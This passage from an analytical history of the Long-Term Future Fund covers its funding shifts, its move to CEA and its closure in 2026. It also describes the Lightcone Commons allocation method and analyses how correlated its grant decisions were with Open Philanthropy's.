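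Neither organisation published a list of the areas. Grantees and others pieced one together, partly in answers to the forum question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024). The clearest cases were the welfare of wild animals and of farmed invertebrates such as shrimp and insects. Alexander Berger, who led Open Philanthropy, said his staff had wanted to explore research on whether digital minds could matter morally, but Good Ventures would not fund it. The head of Leaf, which works with school students, said it was short of money partly because of a new Open Philanthropy policy against community building with minors.

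Oliver Habryka, the LTFF manager, reported that his own organisation, Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, a central forum of the rationalist community, had lost its support too. He also believed that Open Philanthropy avoided anything even close to right of centre in American politics. Other commenters disputed this, pointing to its past grants to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots, and to a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union. Habryka was probably exaggerating, but funding for right-of-centre work had been limited. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would now consider a wider range of such work on AI policy, and would again support work on digital minds.

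Dustin Moskovitz commented at length in the forum discussion. He described energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence as scarcer than money, and wanted to use them on work he felt ready to defend. He had once suggested giving an independent grantmaker a large sum to distribute, so that he would not have to answer for its choices. His team persuaded him that this was naive because critics would hold him responsible anyway.

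If Moskovitz was right, Open Philanthropy could not have avoided the problems he described by sending money through a fund with a different name, as CEA had suggested in 2017. To take over an abandoned area without involving him again, the LTFF would need money from other donors.

Habryka complained in the same discussion that Open Philanthropy had made such people harder to find. He said it had declined to pay for his work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, which he saw as ways to bring in more funders, and had repeatedly discouraged him from doing it. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that Jaan Tallinn was already available to fund those projects, and that a programme running on Open Philanthropy's money would have done little to diversify funding. Habryka answered that he had wanted money for development and staff, not for grants. Moskovitz agreed that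 the field had lost valuable time and accepted much of the responsibility.

### Zhang's case for stepping in

Late in 2024, Zhang argued publicly for keeping the LTFF at a reasonable size. He said someone had to fund early-stage AI safety researchers outside the big laboratories, help talented people change careers, pay for experts who could criticise AI companies, and move quickly into neglected areas. Other funders did parts of this, but none did all of it. A million dollars would pay for about ten person-years of work at $100,000 each. If the money were split evenly, it would support five to ten people in training and two to five established researchers. Zhang considered that close to the minimum and concluded that the fund needed well over $1 million a year.

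He also thought that a well-funded LTFF could fund some of the work Good Ventures had dropped, because Good Ventures had left those areas for reasons other than how much good the work would do. The LTFF was less afraid of bad publicity than most funders and did not limit itself to established fields. The managers were already shifting money away from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. They had become stricter with applications in that area because other organisations were now funding and hiring in it.

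Zhang argued mostly from experience that nobody else would fill the gap. When he joined the fund in January 2022, people were seriously discussing closing it and giving its main work to another organisation. Nearly three years later, many of the proposed replacements had not appeared. One reader liked the argument but wondered about the overlap with Open Philanthropy, which also made grants to people starting their careers. This reader thought the LTFF should ideally leave most of those grants to Open Philanthropy and concentrate on work that Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund. That would have changed the fund considerably, because more than two-thirds of the scholars in a typical round of MATS (formerly SERI MATS) were applying to the LTFF.

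There is no clear example of the LTFF replacing money that Good Ventures withdrew. None of the organisations that answered the forum question named it as a new supporter. Another grantmaker, the Navigation Fund, stepped in through the end of 2026 for Wild Animal Initiative, the insect work of the research group Rethink Priorities, and the Shrimp Welfare Project, which had depended on Open Philanthropy for 80% to 90% of its money. Leaf's head, who also worked a few hours a week for the EAIF, said the EAIF was open to projects with school students.

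Much of this was outside the LTFF's field. Groups working on shrimp or wild animals would more naturally have asked its sister fund, the Animal Welfare Fund, for help. Digital minds fit the LTFF better. Zhang had listed networking events on digital sentience among its good past grants, and Parikh had argued that the community was investing too little in research on AI consciousness. Rethink Priorities found some replacement money for its work on digital sentience, but no long-term commitment, and did not say where the money came from. Lightcone was also within the LTFF's scope, but a grant to a manager's own organisation would have been a poor way to show independence.

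Zhang's argument also depended on the term "well-funded". Good Ventures was giving away hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and even 2% of that would have exceeded the LTFF's annual budget, so the LTFF could have saved a few small projects but not a whole field.

### From Effective Ventures to CEA

The LTFF was also losing its legal host in these years. In November 2023, the trustees of EV UK, the British arm of Effective Ventures, decided to move all of its projects into new, independent organisations (EV UK, 2025). After a settlement with the FTX bankruptcy estate, Effective Ventures' *EV updates* presented the plan as a way to decentralise effective altruism.

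EA Funds instead rejoined CEA, with a target date of 1 July 2025. calebp and colleagues thought it was most likely to survive inside CEA, which had an operations team. EA Funds handled more than $10 million a year and made grants under the laws of many countries, but had little operational expertise of its own.

They also acknowledged that the move could make it harder for projects competing with CEA to get money, and that grantmakers working at CEA might favour its interests in ways nobody could entirely prevent. To protect donors, CEA would keep each fund's donations separate and not use them for its own expenses. The managers would still recommend grants, subject to legal and financial checks like those at Effective Ventures.

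Because of the move, the two organisations processed no new grants in June and July 2025, and requests that arrived after 9 May had to wait until at least August. Some people therefore waited almost three months, even though the LTFF accepted applications on a rolling basis.

The merger also tied the LTFF's host more closely to Open Philanthropy, although independent donors now paid for the fund's grants. The fund still relied on Open Philanthropy for its staff and systems, and calebp and colleagues expected Open Philanthropy to keep paying for EA Funds' operations through its support for CEA. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism general support* (2024) records an award of $8,951,781. CEA's chief operating officer, Anna Weldon, had previously directed internal operations at Open Philanthropy. These ties gave Open Philanthropy no say over individual grants, and calebp and colleagues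 expected its support to come without restrictions. CEA hoped to find other funders to pay more of the operating costs, and had made the most progress with the Animal Welfare Fund.

CEA had much larger plans for EA Funds, and in June 2025 it advertised for a director who would "move (at least) hundreds of millions of dollars". Loïc Watine, who came from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, took the job in January 2026. In *Building sustainable momentum*, Oscar Howie (2026) counted the merger and Watine's appointment as foundations for bringing more donors into effective altruism.

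CEA also resumed the search for someone to run the LTFF full-time. *Head of the Long-Term Future Fund* offered a package of about $157,000 in the United States and cited the Animal Welfare Fund as a model because it had grown from about $3 million to $10 million in a year under full-time leadership. The cause and its donors may have contributed as much to that growth as the person in charge. CEA asked candidates how to reach people who cared about these risks but were not deeply involved in effective altruism, which the ARM Fund's founders had set out to do two years earlier.

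The new head would be free to change the fund's strategy and scope, and the fund would be renamed by default. calebp and colleagues had written in 2025 that CEA would consider renaming any fund whose staff changed significantly, and that the LTFF was the most likely case.

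## August 2026: the fund closes

Caleb Parikh announced on 11 August 2026 that the LTFF would close. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000, and it still had about $3.7 million to give away. Parikh and the other managers had decided to stop working on the fund. They believed donors had trusted them personally to spend the money well, so they closed the fund instead of handing its name to new people. EA Funds launched a replacement the same day, the Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin.

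### Parikh's reasons

Few other funders made grants for AI safety when the LTFF opened. Parikh wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that by 2026 others were handling large numbers of applications for technical research, policy work and career changes, and that funders were working out how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. He was speaking for himself and warned that other managers might disagree with parts of his account.

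Parikh also thought he and the other managers had better uses for their time. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors share the cost of projects and can follow the advice of paid evaluators. Parikh doubted that a shortage of people to evaluate applications was the main obstacle to spending the new money well. He cared more about whether the field could notice important ideas that others had overlooked and then change course quickly, and he didn't think full-time grantmaking was good training for that.

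The last problem was the fund's legal host, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Most of the LTFF's grants caused CEA no difficulty, but many of those that most excited Parikh were legally complex or might have damaged CEA's reputation. These grants went to individuals, for-profit companies, or work close to policy and advocacy, and they took a disproportionate amount of time. Parikh found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities". He thought this trade-off was reasonable for CEA but didn't want to make it himself.

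The fund still faced some outside pressure on its judgment after Open Philanthropy stopped paying for its grants. In 2023, some managers had felt they should defer more to their largest funder. By 2026, Parikh was avoiding certain grants because of his host. He gives no indication that Open Philanthropy wanted those limits, and the problem predated the move to CEA, since Effective Ventures had also found such grants hard to handle.

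### Was the fund short of donors?

Parikh did not give a lack of donors as a reason for closing, and the fund's finances mostly support him. The fund had recently been spending about $320,000 a month, so $3.7 million would have paid for almost a year of grants. In July 2023, by contrast, it had less than $1 million, and its managers were putting approved grants on hold. Independent donors had probably given between $350,000 and $420,000 a month since March 2024, slightly more than the fund was spending.

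Parikh also said that one advantage of his plan for the remaining money was that the managers could spend it without lowering their funding bar much. In 2023 they had more good applications than money, but by 2026 they were apparently worried about finding enough good projects. Any fund might struggle, though, to give away nearly a year's budget quickly.

Money may still have mattered indirectly. The fund was spending well below the $5 million to $15 million a year that its managers had planned. Linch Zhang had warned that a small fund would struggle to recruit a full-time chair, and the fund did have trouble finding one. Busy people might have been less willing to leave a fund that spent $15 million a year. Open Philanthropy's support at its 2022 level, probably at least $2.6 million a year, would have provided part of that money. Parikh did not make this argument, but it is compatible with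 the reasons he gave.

CEA was already planning to give the fund a full-time head and probably a new name. EA Funds described the closure as an agreement with the outgoing managers to wind down the LTFF and present its replacement as a separate fund with a new team. The LTFF that donors knew might therefore have ended soon even if Parikh had been willing to stay as an adviser or part-time manager. He believed part-time grantmakers with other work in the field made better judges, but CEA was building a full-time team.

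Neither EA Funds nor Parikh thought the LTFF's work was finished, which weakens the arrival of other funders as an explanation for the closure. When EA Funds launched the replacement, it argued that small, early projects still needed many more funders. It thought that funders often start with an idea of what should exist and look for someone to build it, while an open call brings in projects that nobody had thought to request. Parikh also wanted to preserve a well-known place where people could apply at any time without an introduction, though the new funders may have made him more comfortable about leaving.

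### The last $3.7 million

The managers kept control of three-quarters of the balance, about $2.8 million, and gave the rest to the Transformative AI Fund. Habryka listed about $2 million from the LTFF as a tentative contribution to the first round of Lightcone Commons. If the LTFF gave that amount, it had roughly $800,000 left to grant to existing applicants through its usual process.

| Destination | Approximate amount | Who would choose the grants |
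|---|---:|---|
| Lightcone Commons, first round | $2.0 million | LTFF managers, with advice from other evaluators |
| Existing applicants and other projects | $0.8 million | LTFF managers |
| Transformative AI Fund | $0.9 million | Lundin's team |

Parikh's post also contained what looks like an earlier draft of the plan, with a placeholder for the new fund's name. In that version, the whole balance would go to the new fund, but the LTFF's managers would still oversee up to three-quarters of it. Lundin would make recommendations on that part, and the managers would make the final decision.

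The gift to the new fund is in tension with Parikh's reason for closing the old one. Donors who gave because they trusted the LTFF's managers had not agreed to trust Lundin. Parikh answered that a fund with no money would have to raise some before it could make a grant or build a track record, and that he believed the plan was faithful to what donors wanted. The managers made the seed grant themselves, as they would any other, and Parikh agreed to advise the new fund.

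Applicants did not have to reapply. The LTFF had already given Lightcone Commons nearly all the applications it had permission to share, and it promised to answer applicants who were still waiting. It might also send promising applications to Lundin's team.

### How Lightcone Commons divides the money

The managers were moving most of the remaining money to Lightcone Commons, a system that one of them, Habryka, had built. It used a version of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's allocation method, the S-Process (Habryka, 2026). Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, had helped develop software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants had used to distribute more than $100 million. Lightcone Commons opened the method to anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year.

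An applicant first describes the project, the people involved, how the money would be used and the practical details. Lightcone's staff read each application and give it several ratings of one to five stars. The evaluators then read the applications that interest them, and they can also recommend projects that never applied.

Each evaluator writes a "funding order", a plan for how they would spend money if they were the only funder. For example, an evaluator might give to project Alpha until another dollar there would do no more good than a dollar given to Beta. The evaluator would then fund both until a third project, Gamma, looked equally good, and continue this way until the money ran out. The plan has to work for budgets of different sizes because the evaluator does not know how much money funders will entrust to them.

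Funders rank the evaluators in much the same way. A funder might give money through Alice until her next recommendations looked no better than Bob's, then split the rest between them. Funders can also choose projects themselves or bring their own evaluators. Habryka estimated that relying on unfamiliar evaluators would take a funder about 10 hours, while choosing projects directly would take about 50.

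The software combines these orders. If two funders or evaluators want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the smaller of the two amounts they want the project to receive. Whoever wants it to receive more pays the difference alone.

Suppose the LTFF has $2 million in a round and Dustin Moskovitz has $5 million. Moskovitz wants a project to receive up to $140,000, and the LTFF wants it to receive up to $210,000. They split the first $140,000 in the ratio of their budgets, so Moskovitz pays $100,000 and the LTFF pays $40,000. The LTFF then pays the remaining $70,000 and spends $110,000 in total.

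Funders can see where their money would go before they commit it. If one changes a budget or an order, the others can respond, and the round ends only after everyone approves their final grants. They then have two months to pay, and Lightcone bars anyone who doesn't from later rounds. Nobody can veto a grant another funder wants to make, although Lightcone can refuse to process it through its own non-profit or company.

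This arrangement makes fungibility easier to see but does not remove it. In the example, if the LTFF had not wanted the project, Moskovitz would have paid the whole $140,000. The LTFF's first $40,000 therefore left him with $40,000 for his next choices, and only the last $70,000 increased what the project received. Funders split the cost of a project only when more than one of them wants it. In 2017, Larks had to ask CEA when a donation to the LTFF would end up somewhere different, whereas a funder on Lightcone Commons can find out by changing the numbers.

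A funder could still leave a popular project out of its order, hoping others would pay for it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had taken part in four rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and was an evaluator in the first round of the Commons, acknowledged in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people could game the method somewhat. He thought they would be obvious if they did, and that honest participants would do well enough.

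Applicants lost some of the convenience of the LTFF's rolling decisions. Habryka planned a round every three months, with answers about two months after each deadline. One reader calculated that applicants might wait up to five months for an answer. Habryka replied that after the first round the average would be nearer two months, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in 2027. For urgent projects, a funder could give someone a budget to make grants immediately. If the next round then funded the project, the first part of that money would reimburse the budget. Habryka expected few of these grants in the first round.

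### Moskovitz's money by another route

Habryka's tentative list of funders for the first round included Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz, whose fortune was behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

| Funder | Tentative amount |
|---|---:|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| Anonymous donor | At least $3 million |
| Second anonymous donor | At least $2 million |
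| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| ARM Fund | About $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 |

These amounts total about $24.3 million, more than two-thirds of what the LTFF gave away in its lifetime. Moskovitz's share was about a fifth and Tallinn's about two-fifths. Habryka expected Moskovitz to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well. Without Moskovitz, the other funders' minimum contributions came to $9.3 million, just under the $10 million that Tallinn required. The anonymous donors might have made up the difference by giving more than their minimum, but on these figures Moskovitz's money helped secure Tallinn's.

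Moskovitz had dropped his earlier idea of giving a large sum to an independent grantmaker. On Lightcone Commons, he could take advice from outside Open Philanthropy (by then called Coefficient Giving), make the final decision about his own money, and rule out whole types of recipient. With the old grants to the LTFF, by contrast, the fund's managers had chosen the recipients after the money arrived.

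Habryka named seven evaluators for the first round. Besides himself, Parikh and Mowshowitz, they were Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI, and the writer Elizabeth Van Nostrand. The list gave Moskovitz more choice than a single set of grantmakers, but Habryka had picked the evaluators, and four of the seven came from two organisations, the LTFF and MIRI. Funders could correct for this by bringing their own evaluators.

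Mowshowitz argued that new donors would otherwise give much of their money to bureaucratic regranting organisations, which tend to be cautious and to make the same mistakes as each other. He also preferred the Commons for a practical reason. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had asked its evaluators to consider more than 200 applications, even after filtering out those without an initial endorsement. They were supposed to spend 30 hours on this, but Mowshowitz sometimes spent several times that and still felt short of time.

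Habryka responded to this strain by letting evaluators ignore applications outside the areas they knew. That should improve their reviews, but an unusual project could now go through a round without anyone studying it closely. One reader asked whether the staff's star ratings would also steer money towards projects that Lightcone liked.

Even funders who choose different projects can run short of money at the same time. In November, Austin Chen, the co-founder of Manifold, wrote in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) that he suspected Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth was heavily exposed to AI. His example of a crash was an 80% fall in the value or revenue of the leading AI companies within two years. One person he consulted passed on an estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, of a 10% chance of a crash, and would have guessed higher if anything. Donations to the LTFF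 had fallen after technology shares and cryptocurrencies lost value in 2022, so a second large donor would have given the fund less protection if both donors' fortunes depended on the same industry.

### A conflict of interest

Habryka was an LTFF manager and also led Lightcone, which would handle more than half of the LTFF's remaining money. To avoid the appearance of a conflict, Lightcone waived its 3% platform fee and the 2% fee for evaluators on the LTFF's contribution. On $2 million, the two fees came to about $100,000.

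A commenter on Parikh's announcement welcomed the waiver but thought it did not address the more important problem, bias in who received the grants. In such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people at the LTFF or Lightcone choosing them. The commenter considered this unavoidable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

The concern is reasonable even though the comment gave no example of a bad grant. Parikh was head of the LTFF and managing director of the ARM Fund, and the two funds had pledged about $4 million to a round in which he was also an evaluator. Both he and Habryka could still earn fees when other funders followed their advice. Parikh wrote that the managers had chosen this plan together, and did not mention Habryka abstaining. However, the platform lets funders and evaluators see each other's funding orders by default, so an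 unusual preference for a friend's project would be easier to notice there than at the LTFF, where a single manager had assessed most applications.

### The Transformative AI Fund

The new fund took over most of the LTFF's work. EA Funds planned to accept applications at any time and to make grants, typically under $150,000, mainly for technical AI safety and AI governance. A small minority of grants would go to other questions about advanced AI, such as whether digital minds might be sentient. For the time being, the fund would support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only if it was connected to AI.

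Lundin had led AI grantmaking at Astralis Foundation and run Meta Charity Funders, and before that had worked in venture capital. According to the short biographies EA Funds published, neither he nor its director, Loïc Watine, had worked at Open Philanthropy. EA Funds was also hiring a grantmaker to work full-time with Lundin.

EA Funds named only one funder, the LTFF, whose seed grant it rounded up to $1 million. At the LTFF's recent rate of spending, that sum would last about three months. EA Funds was looking for donors of all sizes and thought it could use several times that amount.

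Parikh and his colleagues had expected Open Philanthropy's support for CEA, the new fund's host, to keep covering EA Funds' operations. If it still did, the new fund began much as the LTFF had ended, with independent donors paying for grants and Open Philanthropy, under its new name, helping to pay for the people and systems behind them. The new fund would also face the legal limits that had frustrated Parikh, though he understood that CEA was trying to make unusual grants easier.

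Giving What We Can had endorsed the LTFF. It accepted donations for the replacement fund but did not recommend it, because the staff were new and the scope was slightly different (*Transformative AI Fund*). It considered the seed grant a good sign, since the LTFF's managers could have spent the money themselves, and expected to evaluate the new fund in early 2027.

### Results by December 2026

By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced in *The commons without the tragedy* that the first round's grants were decided, and invited readers to see the results. Ought, an AI research organisation that the LTFF had supported in 2018, was also already sponsoring an Epistemics Fund that took applications through the platform, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

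In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) was uneasy about the pace, sensing a return to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022, and asked what Lightcone Commons could do to make it go better this time. Mowshowitz (2026) was more positive and, on 1 December, made the platform a focus of his annual advice to donors in *Giving Tuesday*.

EA Funds had promised a first quarterly report on the Transformative AI Fund before the end of the year, with figures on how quickly the fund answered applicants and a description of what it had funded. It had asked readers to judge the fund by its reports, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

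## Did the fund judge differently from Open Philanthropy?

Donors who wanted a second opinion on Open Philanthropy's choices needed the LTFF to make different mistakes from Open Philanthropy. Independent donors did not guarantee this, because a fund with many small donors can still reject the same applicants as the dominant funder. A fund can also disagree with the dominant funder while depending on its money.

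### What a second judge adds

Suppose that each of two funders wrongly rejects a good project with probability p, and that their errors have correlation r. The correlation is 0 if one funder's mistakes have no connection with the other's, and 1 if the two always make the same mistakes. The chance that both reject the project is

p² + r·p(1 − p).

The first term is the chance that both funders err if their errors are independent. The second is the increase in that chance from their tendency to err together. The table sets p at 0.4 as an illustration, not as an estimate for either funder.

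| Correlation of errors (r) | Both funders reject a good project | Second funder accepts a good project that the first rejected |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 16% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |

A single funder would leave 40% of good projects unfunded. Adding a second funder whose mistakes were independent of the first's would cut that to 16%, but adding one that always made the same mistakes would leave it at 40%.

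A low correlation does not prove that two funders hold different opinions, though. A funder can also fail to fund a good project because it never heard of it or had nobody free to read the application. In an invented example, each funder misses 30% of good projects this way, independently of the other. Their opinions are identical, and each turns down one in seven of the good projects it reads. Each funder then fails to fund 40% of good projects, but only 22% go unfunded by both, which gives a correlation of 0.25. If their opinions were independent as well, 16% would go unfunded by both. In this example, adding a second funder with identical opinions therefore provides three-quarters of the benefit of adding a fully independent one.

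Differences of opinion between funders also carry a risk, because a harmful project needs only one funder to accept it. If two funders each wrongly accept 10% of harmful projects, such a project gets money 10% of the time when their errors always coincide and 19% of the time when their errors are independent. This is a form of the unilateralist's curse, in which several parties can each act alone, so the most optimistic one decides. Linch Zhang, posting as Linch, told donors that the LTFF kept this problem in mind, along with information cascades, in which later judges copy earlier ones and several approvals provide no more evidence than one.

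### Borrowed standards and shared sources

In 2021 and 2022, the LTFF's managers tried to apply a funding bar that all longtermist funders would share. Zhang explained that in practice they tried to peg their bar to Open Philanthropy's. They raised it in November 2022, the same month Open Philanthropy announced that it was raising its own. Asya Bergal, who worked for both, estimated the LTFF's new bar from the funding gaps and available resources she saw across the field. The EAIF later based its spending target on Open Philanthropy's bar for community projects.

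A common bar still leaves room for independent judgment, because two funders can agree on how good a project must be and disagree about which projects are that good. The main harm comes when both bars rise together and a borderline applicant loses both funders at once, just when a second one would be most useful.

In September 2023, a month after EA Funds announced that it would distance itself from Open Philanthropy, Zhang was still measuring the LTFF's bar against Open Philanthropy's. A shortage of money had pushed the LTFF's bar unusually high, and he expected it to return to about Open Philanthropy's level by October. He was not trying very hard to exceed that level in the long run. By the following spring, the bar was back to roughly the level Bergal had estimated, probably more because of donations than because of deference to Open Philanthropy.

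Open Philanthropy's opinions of particular projects also reached the LTFF. Zhang said in the 2023 question session that partial funding from Open Philanthropy played no large part in his own evaluations of projects, with some exceptions. He spent less time checking for reputational harm if Open Philanthropy had already funded a project, because he thought it was fairly good at avoiding such harm. In technical areas where it had experience, such as biosecurity, he might ask its staff for a quick explanation of a grant or, sometimes, of a rejection. He found that they often knew important facts he didn't.

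A grantmaker would be silly to avoid learning such facts. But a grantmaker who hears why another funder rejected an application is more likely to reject it too, even when the reasons are bad. This risk was greatest in biosecurity, where the LTFF had no technical expert of its own in 2023 and had to rely on outsiders.

The hope of another grant also influenced the managers. Some had felt they should defer more to Open Philanthropy while it was giving the fund fixed grants, and Zhang said he would now actively try to reduce its influence on his thinking. After the match ended, the managers had no grant renewal to lose, although Open Philanthropy still helped pay the fund's running costs.

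Open Philanthropy staff had also helped choose the LTFF's managers in 2021. Some connection remained after Bergal left. The fund's Manifund description listed Open Philanthropy grantmakers as advisers while Caleb Parikh was temporarily in charge and the fund was looking for a chair. The same page warned that Open Philanthropy might fund many of the projects the managers liked. Some of the text may have been older, so it is unclear how much these grantmakers still advised the fund.

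Two funders can independently make the same mistake if they ask the same people. Rebecca Kagan's worry about money moving within existing social circles is therefore relevant to the quality of the second opinion as well as to fairness. For example, in the payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), Oliver Habryka explained a $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He had engaged relatively little with her highly technical work and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply. He relied on good references and on the understanding she showed in online discussions. MIRI was paying the other half of her stipend. If Open Philanthropy had looked into Kosoy, it might well have heard from some of the same people.

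The managers also belonged to these circles. Lauro Langosco, a guest manager, was a doctoral student of David Krueger, and the LTFF had helped start Krueger's research group at Cambridge.

### Disagreement inside the fund

The most favourable outside judgment of the LTFF's choices is Claire Zabel's remark, in the EA Funds announcement, about valuable projects that Open Philanthropy had not come across itself. The remark is good evidence that the funds reached different applicants, but weak evidence that they judged applicants differently, because Open Philanthropy agreed with the choices once it knew about them.

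The managers' own views are better evidence. Habryka said in the question session that he disagreed with many of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions. Most of his colleagues worked mainly outside grantmaking. In 2023, they included Lawrence Chan, who worked on safety standards for AI companies at ARC Evals; Thomas Larsen, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group; and Clara Collier, managing editor of the journal *Asterisk*. Parikh said the managers disagreed a fair amount about which approaches to alignment were promising.

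Zhang gave examples of these disputes. One manager might find a research project exciting while another thought it useless for saving the world. Some wanted to back applicants with a strong record or good endorsements even when nobody at the fund believed in the idea, and others gave such evidence less weight. They argued about how much risk of harm to accept and whether to pay doctoral students more than universities normally do. One manager thought the LTFF had made too many biology grants. Another guessed that the most divisive applications were those likely to bring bad publicity and those meant to help people think more clearly.

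The fund tended to back projects that one manager loved, which gave a dissenting view some power. Zhang argued that a grant with one enthusiast was more likely to be an outstanding success than a grant that everybody mildly liked. Zhang and colleagues gave the example of Alignment Ecosystem Development, the non-profit that narrowly won $99,330. Critics inside the fund worried that the non-profit was spread too thinly over about 15 projects, and that weak websites might give newcomers a poor impression of the field. Habryka was not particularly enthusiastic about any single project either, but he had heard of many people the group had helped, and he believed that good infrastructure often helps in small ways that are hard to document.

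Habryka was also willing to fund research that he disagreed with. He recommended $220,000 for a year's work by Alexander Turner. He had mostly found Turner's approach to alignment unpromising, but he thought the LTFF's grants to Turner were probably among its best in recent years. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from that approach, and Habryka thought it was more important to reward work that proved him partly wrong than work whose effects he could predict. A grantmaker who follows this rule will make some grants that his own opinions would rule out, so his mistakes will depend less on those opinions and overlap less with the mistakes of people who share them.

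However, the managers had little chance to use their differences. Suppose three managers read an application, each has an independent 40% chance of missing its merits, and any one of them can get it approved. A good project is then rejected only 6.4% of the time, compared with 40% if one manager reads it. At the LTFF, most applications had only one reader, and one manager admitted that they had been too overwhelmed for several months to discuss grants much. The outcome therefore depended heavily on which manager received the application. Until Bergal left, the person who checked that manager's decision worked for Open Philanthropy.

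### Parikh's answer on diversity

After the August 2023 announcement, a commenter asked Parikh how he would ensure that the separation led to more varied perspectives. Parikh replied that the fund would not deliberately go against Open Philanthropy's view, though he expected it to decide some cases differently. He wanted the managers to find the most cost-effective grants according to the fund's own worldview, and saw no need to divide its grants among all the views held in the wider community. He would consider candidates' worldviews when hiring, but he was mostly looking for grantmaking skill and good reasoning.

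The commenter pointed out that this fitted poorly with the announcement, which had put diversity of perspectives first among the benefits. Parikh agreed, removed a line saying that increasing diversity was not an explicit aim, and promised to think more about the question. According to Linch, the other managers differed on how directly the fund should try to move away from Open Philanthropy's perspectives.

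Parikh had a good reason to avoid opposing Open Philanthropy on principle. A fund that reversed Open Philanthropy's decisions would have a negative r, and fewer good projects would go unfunded, but it would also pay for the bad projects that Open Philanthropy had correctly refused. It is safer to judge each project on its merits, whether or not Open Philanthropy agrees.

Under that approach, the correlation depends on who does the judging, and the LTFF's grant managers changed very little. Nine people wrote its payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, and all of them except Eli Lifland were already managing grants there when EA Funds announced the separation. Bergal's departure was therefore the main staffing change that could have affected the fund's judgment.

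### Grantees before and after August 2023

The LTFF and Open Philanthropy both have public grant databases, but neither lists rejections. Comparing the names in each, before and after the separation, therefore can't settle whether the two funders judged differently. If an LTFF grantee is missing from Open Philanthropy's list, Open Philanthropy may have turned that person down, or the person may never have applied.

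Many names are also missing. Before May 2023, 52 LTFF grantees opted out of public reports. In the next eleven months, another 13 opted out and 25 asked for anonymity. Those 38 people and projects received $1.32 million, about a fifth of the money the managers recommended. One LTFF manager guessed that Open Philanthropy kept between 10% and 40% of its longtermist grants private. A project's money could also go to an organisation that handled its finances, so a search for the project's name might miss it.

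A rough comparison of the grants that managers chose to explain in detail suggests that the fund kept making similar grants after the separation. Before the separation, these included the money for Turner and Kosoy, $23,544 for twelve episodes of a podcast in which Daniel Filan interviewed AI safety researchers, and $22,000 for meetups of readers of the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. Afterwards, they included continued support for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI risk, and for Logan Smith, an independent researcher. Another $40,000 helped Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid turn their research on steering language models into academic papers. The LTFF had already paid $115,411 to a team led by Turner, apparently for part of the same research.

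At least three of the six grants described in the later report thus continued work the LTFF already supported. The managers warned that these grants were probably unrepresentative, and the report covers a period that began three months before the announcement. Even so, there is no sign that the fund had been holding back unusual choices until it was free of Open Philanthropy.

Some changes in what the LTFF funded did not reflect changes of opinion. Its managers remained optimistic about mechanistic interpretability even as they became stricter with applications in that area. In a late-2024 appeal for the fund, Zhang expected it to make fewer grants to people starting their careers and more to those in mid-career or with some training. New courses and training programmes were already helping beginners. Both changes would have made the LTFF's grants look more distinctive in a database, even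 if its managers and Open Philanthropy's staff had agreed about the merits of every project.

A better test would compare the two funders' decisions on applications that both had read. If Bergal's estimate of about 10% overlap also held for the LTFF's roughly 250 grants in 2022, there would have been about 25 such cases that year. The two organisations do not seem to have published such a comparison. In 2023, Linch announced that outside investigators would assess past grants, partly to compare their impact with that of Open Philanthropy's grants. The next payout report contained no results from this work.

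### Who paid first

When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, it claimed that many great organisations, projects and people had received their first funding from the LTFF. This is true of some well-known grantees but not of MATS, the research training programme that Zhang and Bergal both counted among the LTFF's successes.

Open Philanthropy supported MATS before the LTFF did. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* lists three grants totalling $195,000, and Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* dates its first support to November 2021. The LTFF made its grant in June 2022, apparently for a second cohort that Open Philanthropy was already funding.

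| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---:|---|
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $195,000 | First support |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,008,127 | Second cohort |
| June 2022 | LTFF | $316,000 | Eight-week programme |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $3,585,268 | Third cohort |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,669,782 | Fourth cohort |

The November 2022 total combines the awards in Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* and *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars*. For the fourth cohort, Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* lists $428,942, and Open Philanthropy listed another $1,240,840 through AI Safety Support. By the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy had put about $4.8 million into MATS, 15 times the LTFF's grant. It appears to have remained a major supporter. Longterm Wiki's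 *MATS Research — General Support* lists $23.6 million over two years from May 2025, although that entry failed the site's source check.

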